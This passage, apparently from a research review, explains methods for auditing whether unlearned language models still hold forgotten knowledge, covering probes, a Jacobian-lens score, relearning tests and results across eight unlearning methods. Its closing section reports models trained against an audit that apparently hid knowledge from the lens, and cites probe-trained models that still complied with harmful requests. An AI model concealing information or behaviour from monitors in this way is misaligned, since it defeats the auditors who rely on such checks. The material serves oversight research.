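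$$I(Y; B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_\cap$$

The unique part is available only from the original model, so unlearning has removed it. The other part, $I_\cap$, is available from either model, and Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge.

To estimate it, they train two linear probes to predict $Y$, one on each model's final hidden layer, and push the probes to make the same predictions. If $L$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that the two can achieve under this constraint, then

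$$I_\cap = H(Y) - L$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the states. Suppose that half of the questions belong to the forget set, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the probes get the cross-entropy down to 0.6 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.4 bits.

On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the items to forget, and 0.08 bits after RMU, which pushes the states at one layer towards a random direction. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. The retrained model is an important control because the questions contain the authors' names, which a probe might have used to recognise the forget set in any model.

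Residual knowledge also predicted how often later attempts to extract the forgotten material succeeded. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard output-based test of whether a model has seen a text. (The paper also describes these figures as regression coefficients.)

The estimates are rough, however. All the unlearning methods started from the same original model, so the two parts should add up to the same $I(Y; B)$ for every method. In Llama, the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. Also, $Y$ only indicates whether a question belongs to the forget set. A state could therefore encode that the model has seen a question about an author without encoding the answer.

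The low figure for RMU also conflicts with the other tests. RMU's best model had a depth score of 0.667, below the cutoff and fifth among the eight methods. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, standard RMU left the concept vectors even more intact than fine-tuning did. These studies used different models and settings, but their results can all be true. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, RMU updates only three layers, so it can scramble the states without changing what other layers store.

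Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound. A high value is therefore enough to reject an unlearned model, while a low value may only mean that linear probes on the last layer didn't detect the information.

### What a linear probe cannot use

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of face images, shows how large that gap can be. It tests LEACE, which removes an attribute from a set of vectors while changing them as little as possible. LEACE applies one affine map to all the vectors so that the group with the attribute and the group without it have the same mean. This removes everything a linear probe could use on the data LEACE was fitted to, but the groups can still differ in ways other than their means.

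Four points are enough to show the difference. Suppose each face has only two coordinates:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Smiling? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | 1 | no |

This is an XOR pattern, in which the label depends on whether the two coordinates match. Both groups have the mean $(0, 0)$, so a linear score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c$ averages $c$ in each group, whatever the weights. The best a linear probe can do is give every face the same score. A network with two neurons can instead compute

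$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

which is 2 for both smiling faces and 0 for the other two.

He and colleagues ran the experiment on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with vectors from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. They measured the probability that a probe gives a random face with the attribute a higher score than a random face without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

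| Probe after LEACE | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first score is exactly 0.5 by construction, so we can't use it to tell whether the attribute is gone. On new data, the linear probe does slightly better than chance because LEACE estimates the group means from a sample, and they don't match perfectly in other images. The neural network recovers most of what LEACE seemed to remove. It can't have done so by memorising faces, since the people in the test images didn't appear in its training data.

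In the four-point example, an auditor who sees only $x_1$ can't identify the smiling faces with any probe, linear or not, because $x_1$ is 1 for one face in each group, but an auditor who also knows $x_2$ can identify them perfectly. Using the same pattern, He and colleagues show that a vector that reveals nothing about an attribute by itself can reveal it when combined with other information. In a language model, that information might be in another layer or at another token position, so examining each state separately isn't always enough.

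All of this evidence comes from image models and tests only one way of removing information, LEACE. Smiling is also visible in the photograph, whereas an audit of unlearning looks for facts the model learned in training. He and colleagues therefore haven't shown that unlearned language models hide facts in this form. But a language model could use facts hidden this way, because its MLP layers are nonlinear like the small network. Patching has the advantage of passing the state through such layers without training a new probe.

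The comparison with a retain-only model is even more important for a nonlinear probe than for a linear one, because a more powerful probe can more easily learn the task itself.

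## An audit of 398 unlearned models with a linear readout

Patching and trained probes can detect leftover knowledge in an unlearned model, but an auditor also needs to know how easily that knowledge could come back. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Jacobian lens can predict this. They applied the lens to 398 unlearned models and fine-tuned some of them on part of the forgotten material to see how much of the rest returned. They also trained new models to do well on the audit to see whether the score would still be informative.

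### Twenty authors to forget

All 398 models come from *OpenUnlearning* by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), a library of unlearning methods and tests. They are versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. The unlearning targeted 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used for their depth score.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each author. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. In a first draft, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and most book titles contained words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model might have guessed such details without learning them, so Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

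No pretrained model contains facts about these authors, so a developer can make a retain-only model with a short fine-tuning run on the other 180. For facts from pretraining, the developer would have to repeat pretraining without those facts. Dorna and colleagues therefore assume that developers have no retain-only model when they choose the settings for an unlearning method.

This can lead to bad choices. Dorna and colleagues scored the best model from each of eight unlearning methods on forgetting and general usefulness. GradDiff came first on the two combined, with 0.87 out of 1. When they added a measure of similarity to the retain-only model, GradDiff came last with 0.009, because it had suppressed the answers far below the retain-only model's level.

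### Scoring what the lens finds

The audit uses queries that point to an author the model was meant to forget, without giving the name. For each query, Song and colleagues checked whether any token of the name ranked in the lens's top 10 at any examined position in a band of middle to late layers. They chose the band using authors set aside for calibration.

The main score therefore measures whether the model connects a description with an author's name. It doesn't test for a particular fact triple, such as (Carmen Montenegro, genre, historical fiction). Most of TOFU's questions go in the opposite direction, from the name to the fact, and a model could lose the link in one direction but keep it in the other. Song and colleagues also computed a wider score that includes words from the answers, after filtering out words that are too common or too easy to infer.

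They kept only the queries on which the unlearned model states none of the target tokens, since ordinary tests already catch the others. If $A$ is the share of these queries for which the lens finds a target token, the score is

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

All three rates use the same queries. A score of 0 means the lens finds the names as rarely as in a model that never learned them, and a score of 1 means it finds them as often as before unlearning.

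Suppose an unlearned model doesn't state the name on 200 queries. The lens finds part of the name for 90 of them in the unlearned model (45%), for 20 in the retain-only model (10%) and for 120 in the original (60%). The score is then

$$\frac{45 - 10}{60 - 10} = 0.70$$

The retain-only model matters because the lens gets many chances to list part of a name by accident, across ten tokens, several layers and several positions.

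The score becomes unreliable if the original and the retain-only model have rates that are too similar. If the original's rate were 14% instead of 60%, the denominator would be 4 percentage points, and two queries more or less would change the score by 0.25. Scores for different unlearned models also aren't perfectly comparable, because each model has its own set of queries on which it doesn't state the name.

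Unlike the depth score, J-Access is not clipped, so excessive suppression shows up as a score below 0. In the first example, the score would be −0.10 if the lens found the name for only 5% of queries in the unlearned model.

### Results for eight methods

The eight methods differ in how they suppress the answers, but each also tries to preserve the model's other knowledge:

| Method | What the training does | Above retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
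|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the true answers | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| NPO | Makes the true answers less likely than in the original model | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | Like NPO, but without comparing with the original model | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | Favours plausible false answers over the true ones | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| IdkDPO | Favours "I don't know" over the true answers | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
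| IdkNLL | Teaches "I don't know" without penalising the true answers | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | Pushes internal states towards a random direction | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own outputs, with lower scores for the true answers | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| All | | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

For 85% of the models, the lens found the names more often than in the retain-only model. The difference was statistically significant for 73% after correction for the large number of tests. The median was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the retain-only model.

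The 85% isn't an estimate for models that a developer would release. Dorna and colleagues produced many models per method by varying the learning rate and other settings, some of which were bound to be too weak. But Song and colleagues also found high scores among models that pass the usual tests of forgetting and usefulness.

An auditor learns little from IdkNLL's score of 1.00 that the outputs hadn't already shown. In the tests by Dorna and colleagues, the best IdkNLL model had a forgetting score of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for the retain-only model, so it had clearly forgotten too little. IdkDPO also teaches "I don't know" but penalises the true answers, and its median is 0.59. Learning to decline a question seems to leave the connection to the author's name almost intact unless the training also targets the answer.

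SimNPO is a better example of knowledge that output tests miss. Its best model had a forgetting score of 0.32, almost the same as the retain-only model's. Yet 98% of the SimNPO models were above the retain-only level in the lens.

The lens may have missed knowledge that remained in the NPO models, despite their median of 0.00. The best NPO model scored only 0.06 out of 1 for similarity to the retain-only model, so its outputs still differed clearly from those of a model that had never learned about the authors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model that had unlearned TOFU authors with NPO quickly regained the material when fine-tuned on the forgotten questions. That model and its settings were different, so the result doesn't prove that the lens missed something in the 398 models.

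Song and colleagues ran several controls on the lens. The signal disappeared for invented twins of the authors, which no model had seen, and it was stronger for the real targets than for matched decoys. The results also stayed stable when they recomputed the lens after unlearning, which addresses the possibility that unlearning changes a model so much that the original lens no longer fits it. J-Access correlated with the patching-based depth score at −0.72. The negative sign is expected because a high depth score means little knowledge remains. The two methods read the states very differently, although both use the original and a retain-only model as reference points.

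### Testing whether forgotten facts return

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether the others come back. Earlier tests often counted the training steps a model needed to regain what it had forgotten. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this count lacks a baseline, since no particular number of steps separates hidden facts from facts the model has to learn again. They define a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would be the same had the fact been different. For example, successful unlearning of the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, should leave the same weights as if the year had been 1949.

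Deeb and Roger used facts that are nearly impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of historical events, so that fine-tuning on some wouldn't reteach the others. They fine-tuned an unlearned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. For all three unlearning methods they tested, the model's accuracy on facts from pretraining reached at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning.

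The result was different for randomly generated birth years that the researchers had first added by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the unlearned model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy, not much better than guessing on four-option questions. Deeb and Roger tested only one such set of facts, but TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning. Results on TOFU may therefore overstate how durable unlearning would be for facts from pretraining.

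Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights. On TOFU, most methods caused almost no change, which fits their view that the benchmark mainly tests whether a method can undo a small amount of fine-tuning.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about others. They scored answers by ROUGE recall, the share of the reference answer's wording that the model reproduces. They counted a question as revived if its score was less than half the original model's before fine-tuning and at least half afterwards.

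Half is a fairly low threshold, because a model can match some of the wording without knowing the fact. Llama-2-7B's answers scored 0.36 on this measure before it had seen any TOFU author, and 0.98 after training. Song and colleagues therefore gave the retain-only model the same fine-tuning and subtracted its revival rate to get what they call excess revival.

### Forecasts for models and for single facts

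J-Access, measured before the fine-tuning, gave these rank correlations with what happened afterwards:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all tested models | +0.35 |
| The same, adjusted for forgetting and usefulness | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each method | +0.45 |
| The same, with words from the answers included | +0.71 |
| Excess revival, only models that pass the forgetting test | +0.18 |
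| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |

Within each of the eight methods, models with higher scores tended to show more revival, so the lens can detect differences between models unlearned with the same method as well as identify the weaker methods. The wider score's correlation of +0.71 suggests that an auditor who cares about facts should look for words from the answers as well as names.

The strong correlation with recovery speed may arise partly because some models start closer to recovery. A model counts as recovered when the average probability of the right answers reaches half its level in the original model. Methods such as IdkNLL never penalise the true answers, so models trained with them probably start closer to this threshold and need fewer steps. Song and colleagues adjusted for behavioural test results when analysing revival, but report no such adjustment for speed.

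J-Access forecasts resistance to relearning least well for models that pass the forgetting test, which is where an auditor most needs the forecast. The test compares how strongly the unlearned model and the retain-only model favour true answers over false ones, and a model passes if the $p$-value for the difference is above 0.01. Among models that pass, the correlation is only +0.18. These models are more alike than those in the full set, which tends to lower a correlation, but an auditor still can't learn much from a passing model's J-Access about how well it will resist relearning.

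The lens barely predicts which individual facts fine-tuning will revive. Song and colleagues measured how often a revived fact had a higher score before fine-tuning than a fact that stayed forgotten, where chance is 0.5. The lens scored 0.504 when they fixed the direction of the prediction in advance, and 0.555 in another version. The model's probability for the answer did slightly better, at 0.582, and a logit lens reached 0.548. Adding J-Access to the output-based measures improved their forecast by 0.0002. So an auditor can't use the lens to assure a particular person that a model's information about them is permanently gone.

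A model may also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged its general abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou tested 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous knowledge. Their measure of internal change correlated with recovery at 0.65. But three models regained at most about 1 percentage point of accuracy because their general abilities had already collapsed. Auditors therefore need to test general usefulness as well as relearning.

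### A shared path to the answers

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a path that many facts share, and that fine-tuning on a few facts reopens it for the rest. Suppose a model states a fact if $g s > 1$, where $s$ is the strength of the stored fact and $g$ is a factor common to all facts:

| | Fact A, $s = 2$ | Fact B, $s = 1.5$ | Fact C, $s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $g = 1$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
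| Unlearned, $g = 0.4$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on A, $g = 0.7$ | 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

The original model outputs all three facts and the unlearned model outputs none. Fine-tuning on A raises $g$, and B returns even though it wasn't in the fine-tuning data. If J-Access mainly measures $g$, it can predict how easily a model recovers.

However, in this example an auditor who could measure $s$ would know that B returns before C, so the shared path alone doesn't explain why the lens fails to predict which facts return. Song and colleagues attribute this failure to the fine-tuning, which may affect some facts more than others. The lens may also measure each fact too roughly, with errors that average out only over many queries. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

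*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* provides the main evidence for a blocked path. It restored parts of the original model in unlearned versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and OLMo-7B, then measured recovery with a score that is 1 if the output scores match the original's again and 0 if the restoration makes no difference. Restoring the MLP layers' fixed vectors gave a recovery score below 0.001, while restoring both the coefficients on those vectors and the attention outputs gave a score above 0.9.

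The score above 0.9 is less informative than it looks. The restored attention outputs and coefficients come from the original model as it answers the question, so they may already contain the answer.

Changing only the prompt avoids this problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered much of the forgotten knowledge by emphasising keywords in the question, and found that unlearning had disrupted the models' focus on these words. This supports the idea of a blocked path, since a prompt can't restore facts that the weights no longer contain.

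*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a more geometric explanation: unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal states, and fine-tuning easily reverses these changes. Changes along minor directions are harder to reverse, and models unlearned with a method that targets those directions resisted relearning better. Both explanations could be true if the shared path runs mainly along the dominant directions.

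### Training against the audit

If a high score goes with more relearning, a developer might try to lower the score during unlearning. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for names that the lens could find. They trained three models at each penalty strength and compared the averages with other unlearned models:

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
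| Strongest penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, high depth score | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff, low depth score | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, high depth score | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, low depth score | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning rose from 0.283 to 0.387. An auditor who saw only the J-Access scores would have wrongly preferred the models trained with the penalty. The depth score hardly changed, so it showed neither a false improvement nor the increase in returning facts. General usefulness fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

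In the GradDiff and RMU models, which nobody had trained against the audit, low J-Access coincided with little revival. The RMU result of 0.000 is harder to interpret because Song and colleagues report no usefulness score for that model, and a collapsed model would also fail to relearn.

Song and colleagues conclude that the penalised models learned to hide knowledge from the lens. The penalty rewards any change that keeps the names out of the top 10, and moving the information to directions that the lens doesn't decode works as well as deleting it. But they didn't locate the hidden information, and three models per setting is a small sample. The penalty may instead have interfered with the rest of the unlearning. Either way, a lower score no longer indicated better unlearning.

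Other studies have observed this kind of evasion more directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that removing a concept along one direction didn't stop a model from using it, because training moved the concept elsewhere. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against fixed probes for harmful behaviour, and the training loss could reach zero while the models still complied with harmful requests.

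In the second of these studies, models trained with continually updated probes became safer and more honest, and linear probes could still detect harmfulness. Training on internal states therefore doesn't always make later audits useless. The score on a training probe still isn't good evidence, because when the probes were fixed, only new ones fitted from scratch revealed that the harmfulness remained. An auditor should therefore keep at least one readout that the developer hasn't used in training. Choosing the model with the best audit score from hundreds of candidates also somewhat favors models whose problems the audit misses, though much less than training against the audit directly.

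Developers can also use the lens during unlearning without penalising what it finds. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses it to search for chains of other facts that support the one to be forgotten, so that developers can remove some of those too. Using the lens raised the number of candidate chains from 1,018 to 2,632 in a Gemma model and from 2,407 to 3,343 in a Qwen model. Removing the supporting facts made forgetting more thorough but could considerably damage the model's general usefulness. Cutting each chain at as few points as possible reduced the damage.
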